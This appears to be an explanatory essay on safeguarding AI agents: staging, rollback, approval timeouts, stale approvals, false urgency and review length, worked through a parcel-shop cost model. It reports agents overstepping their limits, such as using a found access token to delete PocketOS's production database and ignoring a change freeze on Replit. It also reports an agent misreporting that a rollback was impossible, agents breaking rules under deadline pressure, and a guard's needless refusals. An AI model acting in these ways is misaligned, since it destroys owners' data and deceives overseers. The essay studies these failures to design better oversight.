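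PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted its production database in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage, according to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The hosting company, Railway, published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine while working on an unrelated task. The token gave access to everything in the account, and the agent used it to send a delete command to Railway's programming interface. A person deleting the same data through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but the programming interface deleted it immediately. The command also made the backups look unavailable.

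PocketOS's founder at first believed that neither the database nor any backup could be recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that Railway restored the data within days, apparently in full. Abdelwahab mentions that Railway keeps offsite copies for disasters such as hardware failure, whether or not a customer sets up backups. But customers could hardly have counted on recovery. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another user that a deletion on 13 April through the same command was permanent. On 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48-hour window now covered the programming interface too. This raised u for every agent using the interface, although neither the agents nor the command had changed.

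An agent can be wrong about whether it can undo an action, so its opinion alone is not enough evidence. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin described how an agent on the coding platform Replit had deleted a live database despite his instructions to freeze all changes. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

Other owners fared worse. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database it had mistaken for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). Another agent, with access to a production server, reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire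 edit weeks before release*, the show could not air, which suggests that no usable copy was readily available.

These stories can't give a value for u because the news seldom covers successful restores from backup. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. But Cyera sells protection against such damage, and calculating a failure rate would also require a count of agents' actions.

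### Holding effects back until the task is done

With staging, the agent prepares its changes in isolation and the system applies them only after approval, so a mistake can be caught before it takes effect. In May 2026, a Railway user, danniel-porto (2026), reported in the support thread *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that Railway's own agent had erased a database that had no backup. A support bot replied that the user's screenshots showed the changes as discarded, and that the deletion had therefore never taken effect.

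*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies staging to whole tasks, using the database idea of a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect together or not at all. Suppose an agent has to find out why a website went down. It reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, writes a note to a file and drafts a message for the team's chat channel. Each step looks reasonable, but the key may end up in the message.

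Cordon runs at the point where the harness passes a proposed action to a tool. It groups all four steps into one transaction and edits the file in a shadow copy of the workspace. The agent sees its note there and can keep working while the real file stays unchanged. Cordon puts the chat message in an outbox and records its destination and the earlier results that contributed to it. It also tracks how results derive from one another, so it can connect the message to the secret key through the summary even if the key no longer appears word for word.

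When the agent has finished, Cordon checks the whole transaction for secrets being sent to unauthorised places, sensitive changes based on untrusted text, and deletions of more than a set number of files. If the transaction passes, Cordon records what it is about to do, then copies the shadow changes into the real workspace and releases the messages in the outbox. If the transaction fails, Cordon discards the shadow copy and cancels the messages. It can also hold a single message for a person to approve. Cordon does not guarantee that a message can be undone once it has left the outbox. If it cannot observe a tool's effects, it either blocks the tool's actions or records that they were outside its protection.

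The researchers tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed these workflows around risks that emerge across several steps, the kind Cordon checks for, so the result shows that the mechanism works but gives little idea of its miss rate elsewhere. Even in a random sample, 45 successes in a row would be compatible with a miss rate of about 6%.

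Tasks took an average of 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it when a reviewer approved everything. This 23% increase includes the wait for approval. When the reviewer rejected risky actions, the average fell to 23.6 seconds, partly because the agent stopped early. On harmless tasks from two standard benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. This is some evidence against frequent false alarms, although the researchers did not report a false alarm rate.

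### Acting first and rolling back

Snapshots let the agent act for real and return to an earlier state if something goes wrong. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines them with compensation, which reverses changes on remote services. It runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment on the user's machine. Between tool calls, it can freeze the sandbox and save its files and the memory of its running programs, copying only what has changed since the last snapshot. For a remote database, it saves the affected rows before each change and notes which rows the agent has added. To roll back, it reverses the database changes from latest to earliest, then restores the sandbox. It rejects any request it doesn't know how to reverse.

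Saving snapshots adds little time because Planarian does much of it while the agent waits for the language model to respond. Taking a snapshot after every tool call added 1% to the completion time of nine system administration tasks, compared with 20% for taking a full snapshot each time. On 50 tasks with a remote database, the overhead was 3%. But the prototype can reverse only database commands, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data.

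The main difference between Planarian and Cordon is when people outside can see a change, rather than overhead. With Planarian, a wrong price is live in the remote database until somebody rolls it back, and a customer may order at that price in the meantime. With Cordon, nobody outside can see a staged change until it is released, but they can't use it before then either. Staging therefore suits changes that others will act on quickly, while snapshots suit work that stays within the sandbox, where it is acceptable to fix a mistake after somebody notices it.

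Rolling back also discards good work done after the snapshot, so U should include that loss. Zhai and colleagues tested a method that rolls back only as far as the first action that conflicts with a user's new instructions. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, it did about as well as starting again and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps.

A rollback can cause new harm. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that pays a bill and then returns to a snapshot taken before the payment, which doesn't reverse the payment at the bank. An ordinary program that repeated the payment would send the same reference number, so the bank could recognise the duplicate. A language model may generate a different number, in which case the bank pays twice. None of the 12 agent frameworks in the paper's survey guaranteed that an action would take effect only once. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's memory together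 with its environment but keeps a record of earlier attempts. This may help the agent avoid repeating its mistakes, but it doesn't help the bank recognise a duplicate payment.

Finally, software can look for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a person recorded, for each tool, which other tool reverses it and how much is lost in doing so. Before a call runs, POLAR searches these entries for a sequence of actions that would undo it. It scores each step from 0 to 1 and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step. A reviewer could read the sequence and see, for example, that undoing a booking means paying a cancellation fee. POLAR doesn't test the sequence by running it, so it might not work.

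The main experiment had no reviewer, and POLAR refused every call that scored below 0.80. Average task reward rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task domain. On airline tasks, four weaker agents gained 0.11 to 0.18 points, while the strongest agent's reward fell from 0.66 to 0.54. On retail tasks, its reward fell from 0.38 to 0.17. The decision rule from the parcel example suggests a reason. POLAR's score covers how much an agent could recover but leaves out p and A, and when p is low, as with a strong agent, more of the refusals are needless. Reward doesn't measure how much harm the refusals prevented.

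### Wrong labels, long chains and untested backups

Few agents have any of these mechanisms, judging by the research literature. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 (6%) offered any form of rollback, which could mean restoring the agent's own records, compensating for a half-finished task or undoing effects on the outside world. The last of these is even rarer. The sample covers publications, not products, so it doesn't show how many deployed agents offer rollback.

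Treating reversible and irreversible actions differently also depends on labeling them correctly. In *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a gate stops irreversible tools under certain conditions and lets reversible ones through. Each tool has a fixed label, and the researchers acknowledge that this fails when an action's reversibility changes, as when a refund settles. The label "no effect" can be wrong too. Zhai and colleagues apply it to fetching a web page, but the request sends the page's address to an outside server, and an agent that has read planted instructions could put a secret in that address.

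Wrongly labelling an action reversible can cost far more than wrongly labelling it irreversible. In the example of the parcel worth 500, if the agent believes that u is 97% when a recall is impossible, it posts the parcel unchecked at an expected cost of 50, whereas checking would have cost 7.8. If it believes that a recall is impossible when u is 97%, it runs a needless check and loses about 0.6. An agent should therefore treat an action as irreversible when it does not know whether the action can be undone. The reviewer's attention limits how far this rule can be applied, as Metere also argues.

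Actions that are each labelled correctly can still cause harm together. Suppose an agent deletes a backup on Monday, which does no harm while the original exists, and overwrites the original on Tuesday, which would do no harm if the backup still existed. A reviewer who judged each step by its label could approve both and lose the data. Small losses can also add up. If cancelling a booking loses a tenth of its price, POLAR can give the booking a score of up to 0.9, and ten such bookings together still score 0.9, although cancelling them all would cost as much as one whole booking. Cordon examines the whole task, so it handles such chains better, but each new task starts a new transaction, and it could miss the data loss if Monday's and Tuesday's work were separate tasks.

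An undo that nobody has tried may not work. In Cordon's tests, the researchers let an agent make a mess of a workspace, then tried to restore it with the ordinary restore command in Git, a widely used system for tracking versions of code. Typically 73 differences from the original remained, and the agent could not resume its task in any of 15 trials. A more thorough Git clean-up let it resume in 12 trials but failed in the other three because Git had not restored the files' permissions. Cordon's rollback left no differences, let the agent resume in all 15 trials, and took a median of about four milliseconds.

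In the formula, u is the chance that somebody notices the mistake in time multiplied by the chance that the undo then works. If the shop notices 98% of its mistakes in time and 97% of its recalls succeed, each figure is above the 95.7% needed to post the parcel worth 500 without a check. But their product is 95.1%, so the check is worthwhile again. Practice restores can measure how often the undo works, though it takes almost 70 in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate exceeds 95.7%. They can't measure how often people notice mistakes, because everyone in a practice restore already knows that something has gone wrong.

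## When does waiting itself do harm?

The parcel examples have so far left out delay. Suppose each minute of waiting costs d = 0.5, in the same units as the other costs. A wait of T minutes, including time in the queue, then raises the cost of a check from c to c + dT. If a clerk answers after ten minutes, the check costs 1 + 5 = 6, and the expected cost of checking becomes 7.8 + 0.01L. Checking now has a lower expected cost than posting at once only when L is above about 87, and a lower expected cost than abstaining only when L is below 220. Without the delay, that range was 31 to 720.

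Each extra minute of waiting raises the lower limit on L by about 5.6 and reduces the upper limit by 50. The limits meet at L = 100 when the wait reaches 12.4 minutes, and after a longer wait no check is worthwhile at any stake. When an address waits forty-one minutes for the clerk, the delay alone costs the shop 20.5, twice what it would lose by dropping the shipment. A more accurate clerk would help only a little, since even a check that was never wrong would not be worth a wait of more than 16 minutes.

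The limit is the same for every parcel because a verdict can never save more than 7.2, which is 0.72A. The longest worthwhile wait is therefore

(0.72A − c) / d

If dropping the shipment meant a loss of 100 instead of 10, the agent could justify waiting up to 142 minutes. Long waits therefore suit actions that are very important but would work just as well a few hours later.

### Steady costs and hard deadlines

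The harm from delay seldom grows at a steady rate. Horvitz and Seiver (1997), in *Time-Critical Action*, distinguish urgency, where the loss keeps growing, from a deadline, where waiting does little or no harm until a certain moment and then a lot. They developed these ideas through work on trauma care and NASA's mission control.

Whether waiting has a steady cost or a deadline affects which reviewer to ask. Suppose one clerk always answers after ten minutes. Another answers after one minute nine times in ten and after 91 minutes the rest of the time, which also averages ten. If waiting costs a steady 0.5 a minute, either clerk's delay costs 5 on average. Now suppose waiting costs nothing unless the parcel misses the courier's collection, which costs 8. Half an hour before collection, the first clerk is always in time, while the second is late one time in ten, at an average cost of 0.8. Five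 minutes before collection, the first clerk is always late and costs 8, while the second still costs 0.8. For a parcel with L = 100, a verdict is worth 6.2 after the clerk's fee, which is more than 0.8 but less than 8, so with five minutes left the shop should ask only the second clerk. When there is a deadline, the shop needs to know what share of answers arrive in time, because average latency is a poor guide.

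Often nobody knows exactly when the deadline is. If the courier may arrive at any moment in the next hour, each minute of waiting adds about 0.13 to the expected loss (8 divided by 60), so a constant d is again a fair approximation.

Delay can also raise the confidence an agent needs before acting. Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, show that the probability threshold rises as the benefit of acting falls. In the LookOut example, where unwanted help did four times as much harm as wanted help did good, the program needed to be 80% sure. If a delay halved the benefit, the program would need to be 89% sure. While an agent waits for better evidence, the threshold may rise faster than its confidence.

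### When an approval goes stale

A check establishes that an action was right at the time of the check. In a live test from *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), an agent read a file and asked for permission to overwrite it. While the request waited, a second session obtained approval for its own change and saved a newer version. The system then released the first approval, which nobody had revoked, and overwrote the newer work. It had rechecked who was asking, which file and operation the approval covered, and whether the permissions had changed, but it had not compared the file with the version the agent had read.

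A small chance of such a change can outweigh the benefit of a check. Suppose a parcel with L = 500 is waiting for the clerk and, one time in a hundred, a colleague sees the unsent order and posts the item by hand. Releasing the approved parcel then sends a second one, which we can also count as a loss of 500. Even if the delay does no other harm, this raises the expected loss from checking from 7.8 to 11.9, so the agent would do better to abstain.

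How fast approvals expire depends on the system. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) tested whether actions proposed in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and an online marketplace, would still be acceptable some steps later. After eight steps, between 3.4% and 24.7% of initially correct approvals were no longer correct. Faster review would help more in some systems than in others. In the marketplace, the share of proposals whose verdict changed, in either direction, rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. In the sensor network, it was already near 48% after one step and hardly rose after that, so a reviewer there would have to answer within a single step to make much difference.

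Shraga and colleagues then gave each approval an expiry date. Their rule divides the distance from the safety limit by the recent rate of change. If the network is losing 6% of its data packets against a limit of 10%, and the figure has lately moved by one percentage point per step, an approval lasts four steps. This cut the share of expired approvals to between 0 and 1.8%. The rule assumes that the recent pace will continue, so a sudden jump can make it fail. It also blocks some actions that would have been fine. The researchers examined the effect of these blocks in only one of the five systems, where average performance held up.

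The alternative is to test the conditions again when the action takes effect. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of doing this in a real database. Suppose an agent has permission to put a validated copy of some data into use. It should stop if the copy fails a later validation, but not if somebody adds an audit note. A guard that checks the record's version number stops it in both cases, because both changes alter the number. When the changes were harmless, this guard blocked 80% of actions, while a guard that tested a list of safety conditions blocked none. Neither guard let an unsafe write through when the list covered the danger. When the researchers introduced five hazards that the list did not cover, all five got past the guard that relied on it.

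The test must also be part of the write itself. When the researchers timed a change to fall between the check and the write, software that checked before writing made unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as software that did not check at all. Testing the conditions within the write took a median of 0.19 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with any human review.

The shop's clerk should therefore approve the parcel on stated conditions: the order is still open, nobody has already sent the parcel, and the address has not changed. Software can check these at the moment of release. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) adds that the approval needs rechecking too, in case somebody has withdrawn it or the agent has already used it. Some of this rechecking is necessary even without a reviewer. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) points out that a web page can change during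 the seconds a browsing agent spends deciding what to click.

### What should happen when nobody answers?

An approval request without a time limit can stall an agent indefinitely. AWS warns against this in *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, and recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default when it times out. The safe default depends on the action. The table gives the losses from the moment time runs out, where T₂ is the second reviewer's response time and i is the loss from an interim step that stops the delay from doing further harm.

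| Default | Expected cost | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | pL | pL is below A and below the cost of any further check |
| Refuse | A | A is below pL and below the cost of any further check |
| Ask another reviewer | c + dT₂ + 1.8 + 0.01L | A verdict is still worth its price and dT₂ is below i |
| Take an interim step and keep waiting | i + c + 1.8 + 0.01L | A verdict is still worth its price and i is below dT₂ |

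As an interim step, the shop could give the parcel to the courier to hold at the depot until the clerk releases it. Suppose this step itself costs 1 and asking a second clerk would take four minutes. For a parcel with L = 100, proceeding or refusing costs 10, asking the second clerk costs 5.8, and using the depot costs 4.8. At L = 15 the agent should just post the parcel, and at L = 1,000 it should refuse.

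These figures hold only if the clerk's silence is unrelated to whether the request is wrong. If the clerk answers easy cases at once and puts off doubtful ones, an unanswered request is more likely than average to be wrong. If that doubles p to 0.20, refusing has a lower expected loss than proceeding once L exceeds 50, rather than 100.

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank included both defaults in their 1978 scale of ten levels of automation for undersea vehicles. At the fifth level, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At the sixth, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. The two levels differ only when the person doesn't respond, so choosing between them means comparing pL with A. If the reviewer is absent, the sixth level gives the same protection as no check, and the shop still has to wait.

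An agent must not make that choice for itself. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for generating safety tests, counts treating silence or delay as permission for a decision that needs human approval as a failure. A timeout the user set in advance for small, low-risk actions is different, because the user has already given permission.

### Handing the decision back and forth

A project at the University of Southern California had problems both with waiting indefinitely for a user's answer and with a simple timeout. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the project's software assistants, each called Friday, which helped researchers arrange meetings. At first, a Friday would ask its user whether he would attend and wait indefinitely for a reply, while his colleagues sat in the meeting room not knowing whether he would come. The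 team then let each Friday decide for itself after five minutes. One wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

The researchers replaced the fixed rule with planned sequences. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent does. (Here A stands for the agent, not for the cost of abstaining.) A sequence can also include a step that buys time, such as postponing the meeting once by a quarter of an hour. If the quality of each party's decisions stays constant, the expected value of waiting until time T and then letting the agent decide is

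∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [Q_A − W(T)]

The first term covers every moment at which the human might answer. P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, Q_H is the quality of the human's decision, and W(t) is the harm done by waiting until t. The second term covers the case where no answer comes, and Q_A is the quality of the agent's own decision. The project ran a system based on this model around the clock for months, and the system made many thousands of these choices. Users could also forbid particular actions, because some always wanted to make certain decisions themselves.

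The formula implies that if the human is equally likely to answer in any given minute and each minute of waiting does the same harm, waiting is as worthwhile after an hour as it was at the start. The agent should then either wait until the human answers or not wait at all. A timeout makes sense when a deadline is approaching, or when silence suggests that nobody is there.

Suppose a parcel has L = 100, there is no second reviewer, and the clerk takes ten minutes on average to answer when she is at her desk. Her answer saves 6.2, so while she is there, each minute of waiting gains an expected 0.62 and loses 0.5. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that she has gone home. After about eight minutes of silence, the probability that she is still there has fallen from 90% to 81%. The expected gain from another minute no longer justifies the loss, so the agent should stop waiting.

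### When refusing is the dangerous choice

Refusing to act is a safe default only if things stay as they are. Horvitz and Seiver note that the harm from delay depends on the state the system is left in. Their examples include a patient who is bleeding internally and a rocket engine whose exhaust is getting hot enough to destroy the engine's parts.

An agent might face a milder version when it finds a company password on a public website and proposes to disable it. Suppose disabling a password needlessly does 50 units of harm, leaving a leaked one in use does 1,000, and the agent is wrong one time in ten. Acting at once would then do 5 units of harm on average. Having to obey a check that was right nine times in ten would raise the average to about 90, even if the check were instant, because it would wrongly stop nine of every hundred such actions.

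Fighter aircraft have an automatic system for a much more extreme case, when they are about to hit the ground. Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 and was less than four seconds from impact. The aircraft rolled upright, climbed and levelled off by itself. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

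An automatic ground collision avoidance system does not ask for permission, because the pilot may be unable to give it, but it waits as long as it can. Pilots ignore or switch off warning systems that bother them needlessly, as LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) explain in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Aviation Today (2018) reported that, in testing, an alert pilot could still prevent a crash until 1.5 seconds before it was too late. If the pilot has not reacted by then, the system can assume an emergency. The lack of reaction is strong evidence that it should intervene, and there is no time to gather more.

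An automatic rescue can also cause accidents, for instance if the system's terrain map is wrong. Drawing on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, LeClair and colleagues argue that a safety system must be checked for collisions it might cause, as well as those it prevents. For small civilian aircraft, they propose that the system may fail to clear the terrain at most once in 1,000 flight hours. They would allow it to create a collision risk of its own at most once in 100,000 hours while cruising, or once in 10,000 near airports. They also require that the pilot be able to disconnect it immediately.

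### When the human and the machine disagree

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last minute. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his order. Both aircraft descended and collided, and all 71 people on board died.

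The controller did not know what TCAS had advised. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, but he was working alone and busy with another aircraft at a different screen, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. The crews also had no shared rule for what to do when the controller and TCAS disagreed. The Tupolev's manual gave the controller priority, while the Boeing's operator had clear instructions to follow TCAS. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control but also told pilots to follow it when the two disagreed.

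The investigators concluded that TCAS must take priority, because a crew that stops to consult the controller after an advisory may run out of time to avoid a collision. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* recounts that the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules accordingly in November 2003.

An agent with a timeout can face a similar conflict. If the shop's clerk refuses a parcel just after a second clerk has released it, someone must have already decided whose answer counts, and the first clerk needs to know that the parcel has left. Aviation's solution does not automatically apply here, because TCAS had current data on both aircraft and could coordinate their movements, while an expired timer contains no information about the customer's address. A late refusal from someone who knows that the customer has moved should still stop the parcel if possible.

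### False urgency

If urgency lets an agent skip a check, anyone who wants the check skipped can claim urgency. Agents are susceptible to such claims. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose suppliers for a company under a rule that required certified ones, which cost nearly twice as much and delivered several days later. Models broke the rule under several kinds of pressure from employees, including a claimed deadline. In *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated marketplace, attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107 when the instructions included sales targets and deadlines. The number rose for all five models, though the experiment does not separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the targets.

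Agents also judge time badly when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), negotiating agents closed more deals when they were vaguely reminded each turn that the deadline was near than when they were told the actual time remaining. An agent's sense of urgency may therefore depend more on how its instructions are worded than on how much time is left. A hold can also put pressure on an agent. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) finds that agents depart from the rules as compliant actions become burdensome, delayed or impossible, and an agent waiting for a slow reviewer faces such a delay.

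In the parcel example, exaggerating d is less dangerous than exaggerating A, the claim that something terrible will happen unless the agent acts now. An agent that put d at 5 instead of 0.5 would cut the longest worthwhile wait from 12.4 minutes to about 75 seconds. This does limited damage by itself, because urgency doesn't justify acting unchecked, and an agent that has no time to check should still abstain when L is above 100. But if no check can finish in time and the agent puts A at 200 instead of 10, the rule favours posting an unchecked parcel worth up to 2,000.

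A design could therefore require separate evidence that the deadline is real and that missing it would do serious harm. A courier's timetable, a bank's cut-off time or a monitoring alarm can establish the deadline if the agent can read the source but not alter it. An email saying that an account will close in ten minutes is not enough, because an attacker could have written it. The estimate of harm should come from figures that the user set beforehand for that kind of action. The request should also record when the agent first learned of the deadline, because an agent that knew in the morning about a 5 p.m. deadline but waited until 4:55 to ask created the emergency itself.

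Even honest claims of urgency will often be mistaken. Suppose 50 in 1,000 actions are urgent, and an agent flags all of them along with one in ten of the others. Only about a third of the 145 flagged actions are then urgent. If a flag allows the agent to carry out the full action, each false alarm lets an unchecked action through. If it allows only an interim step, such as sending the parcel to the depot or suspending a payment, a false alarm leads only to that step, and a real emergency still gets an immediate response.

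## How long should a review take?

In the parcel example, the clerk's check is right nine times in ten, however long it takes. Real reviewers are usually more accurate when they spend more time, because a second lookup catches errors the first missed and a careful reading catches more than a skim. But each extra minute delays the action and takes more of the reviewer's time. So the shop has to decide how long a check should take as well as whether to run one.

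### Gathering evidence until it is enough

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the classic answer during the Second World War. According to QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem*, the question had first gone to Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, analysts at a US government research group. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, Wald (1945) describes a plan for collecting evidence until it is strong enough to choose one of the two courses, instead of fixing the amount beforehand.

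Suppose the shop can check an address against several independent sources, each right nine times in ten. A refutation is nine times as likely for a bad address as for a good one, and a confirmation is one ninth as likely. The product of these factors is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the verdicts so far favour "bad" over "good". The shop stops when the ratio reaches one of two bounds:

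Drop the parcel if the ratio is at least (1 − β) / α

Post the parcel if the ratio is at most β / (1 − α)

Here β is the miss rate and α the false alarm rate that the shop will accept. If both are 1 in 82, the bounds are 81 and 1/81, so the shop stops once one kind of verdict leads the other by two. This takes 2.4 checks on average, because the first two verdicts match for 82% of addresses. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses the logarithms of the same bounds to test whether an AI agent has become less reliable.

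The shop can derive its bounds from costs instead of picking error rates. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) analyses a decision-maker who can, at every stage, either stop and act or pay for more evidence. For a parcel with L = 1,000 and checks that cost 1 each, the cheapest rule is to keep checking until confirmations outnumber refutations by two, or the reverse. This costs 4.76 on average, compared with 5.52 for the earlier plan of a lookup and a call, which dropped a parcel at the first refutation. The new rule costs less because it checks again when the first refutation may be a false alarm.

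If each check also delays the parcel by two minutes, at 0.5 a minute, the cost of a check doubles to 2. More expensive evidence moves the bounds closer together, so the shop should now drop a parcel as soon as refutations outnumber confirmations, but it should still wait until confirmations lead by two before posting it.

All this assumes that each check adds new evidence. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that repeated checks can become less informative when some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose one in ten bad addresses passes a check. If the results of each check are independent, one in 100 passes twice. But if one bad address in ten always passes because it is wrong in every database, and the rest never pass, one in ten still gets through after 20 checks.

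The agent may also tailor its answers to the reviewer. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person puts a series of checks to a language model about its claim and rejects the claim at the first failure. If a false claim passes each check at most 10% of the time, allowing for the person's mistakes, then requiring two checks limits the chance of accepting a false claim to 1%, however the model adapts its answers.

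Sequential tests can also run while an agent works. *E-valuator* (2025) scores an agent's steps as they happen and can flag a failing run before it ends, at a false alarm rate the user chooses. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) decides which language model to ask next and when to stop, and penalizes delay at an increasing rate. The two-stage classifiers in some deployed agents apply a similar idea, with a quick check for clear cases and a slower one for the rest.

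More rounds of review can do harm if the reviewer also edits the work. Once a plan is likely enough to be correct, another repair is more likely to break it than to fix it. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) calculates this threshold as about a 95% chance of being correct in a favourable setting and 29% in a difficult one. If a plan has a 50% chance of being correct, another round therefore helps in the first setting but does harm in the second.

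Psychologists describe quick human choices with the drift-diffusion model, a continuous version of Wald's test. Noisy evidence drifts towards the right answer until it reaches one of two bounds. *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy* separates the distance between the bounds, which changes when people are told to be fast or careful, from the drift rate, which is how quickly a person takes in evidence. If a person errs 10% of the time, doubling the distance cuts errors to 1.2% but makes decisions take 2.4 times as long. A higher drift rate makes decisions faster and more accurate.

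Harder cases do not always deserve more time. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* explains that people who want to maximise their rewards over a fixed period should decide quickly when the evidence is very clear or when there is none to find, and deliberate longest in between.

### How long to search for a fault

Reviewing an agent's work is often a search for a fault that may not be there. Koopman developed a theory of search for the US Navy in the 1940s, and *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies it to AI-assisted work. Suppose the shop's agent drafts a supplier order that has probability q of containing a fault, such as a wrong quantity. If there is a fault, the reviewer takes m minutes on average to find it. If the reviewer is equally likely to find it in each minute that it remains hidden, the chance that they still haven't found it after V minutes is e^(−V/m).

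Let R be the cost of repairing a fault that the reviewer finds, and L the cost of one that escapes, both in minutes of work. The expected cost of a V-minute review is then

V + qR(1 − e^(−V/m)) + qL e^(−V/m)

Another minute of review costs one minute. It finds a fault with a probability of about q e^(−V/m) / m, and each fault found saves L − R. The reviewer should stop when the expected saving has fallen to one minute:

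q e^(−V/m) (L − R) / m = 1

Solving for V gives

best review time = m ln(q / q*), where q* = m / (L − R)

If q is below q*, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the reviewer should not look at all.

Suppose a fault takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to sort out if it isn't caught. In minutes, m = 5, R = 10 and L = 600, so q* is 0.85%.

| Fault rate (q) | Best review time | Share of faults found | Faults that escape per 1,000 drafts |
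|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

When the agent's fault rate falls from 10% to 1%, the best review becomes 11.5 minutes shorter, but just as many faults escape. The reviewer stops when the chance of an undiscovered fault has fallen to q*, so a better agent only lets the reviewer stop sooner. The escape rate improves only once the agent's fault rate is below q*. A manager who judged reviewers by the share of faults they found would see it drop from 92% to 15% and might think they had become careless. If the shop uses the saved time to process ten times as many orders, ten times as many faults will escape.

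Making faults easier to find does lower the escape rate. If showing each quantity next to last month's in the draft halves m to 2.5, about four faults per 1,000 escape. The best review then falls to 7.9 minutes at q = 10% but rises to 2.1 minutes at q = 1%, because a minute of searching now achieves more. But if holding up the order costs as much per minute as the reviewer's time, q* doubles, the best review is 3.5 minutes shorter, and twice as many faults escape.

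These results assume that the reviewer knows q and sets the review time in advance. They also depend on the shape of the search curve. When Lijo let the chance of finding a fault rise or fall during the search, the logarithmic formula failed and the escape rate was no longer constant. If the reviewer stops at the first fault, q* becomes a bound like Wald's, because the reviewer otherwise reads until the probability that a fault remains falls to q*. The escape rate is then slightly higher for a better agent, at 0.84% for one with a 2% fault rate compared with 0.60% for one with a 30% fault rate.

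The model also assumes that each draft has at most one important fault, that repairs are sound, and that there are no false alarms. It uses the same m for the hundredth draft of the day as for the first, which is doubtful given approval fatigue.

### Trusting the agent too much

Suppose the reviewer believes that the fault rate is k times lower than it is. As long as the believed rate is still above q*, the review is m ln k minutes shorter and k times as many faults escape. Counting the damage they do, the average cost per draft rises by

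m(k − 1 − ln k)

If the true fault rate is 10% and the reviewer believes it is 1%, the review lasts 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and the reviewer misses 85 faults per 1,000 drafts instead of 8.5. The net loss averages 33.5 minutes per draft. Overestimating the fault rate by the same factor loses only 7 minutes, so a reviewer who is unsure should assume the fault rate is higher than it seems.

The size of the loss depends on the search curve, but Lijo proves that, for any curve, underestimating the fault rate never makes a reviewer search longer or let fewer faults through.

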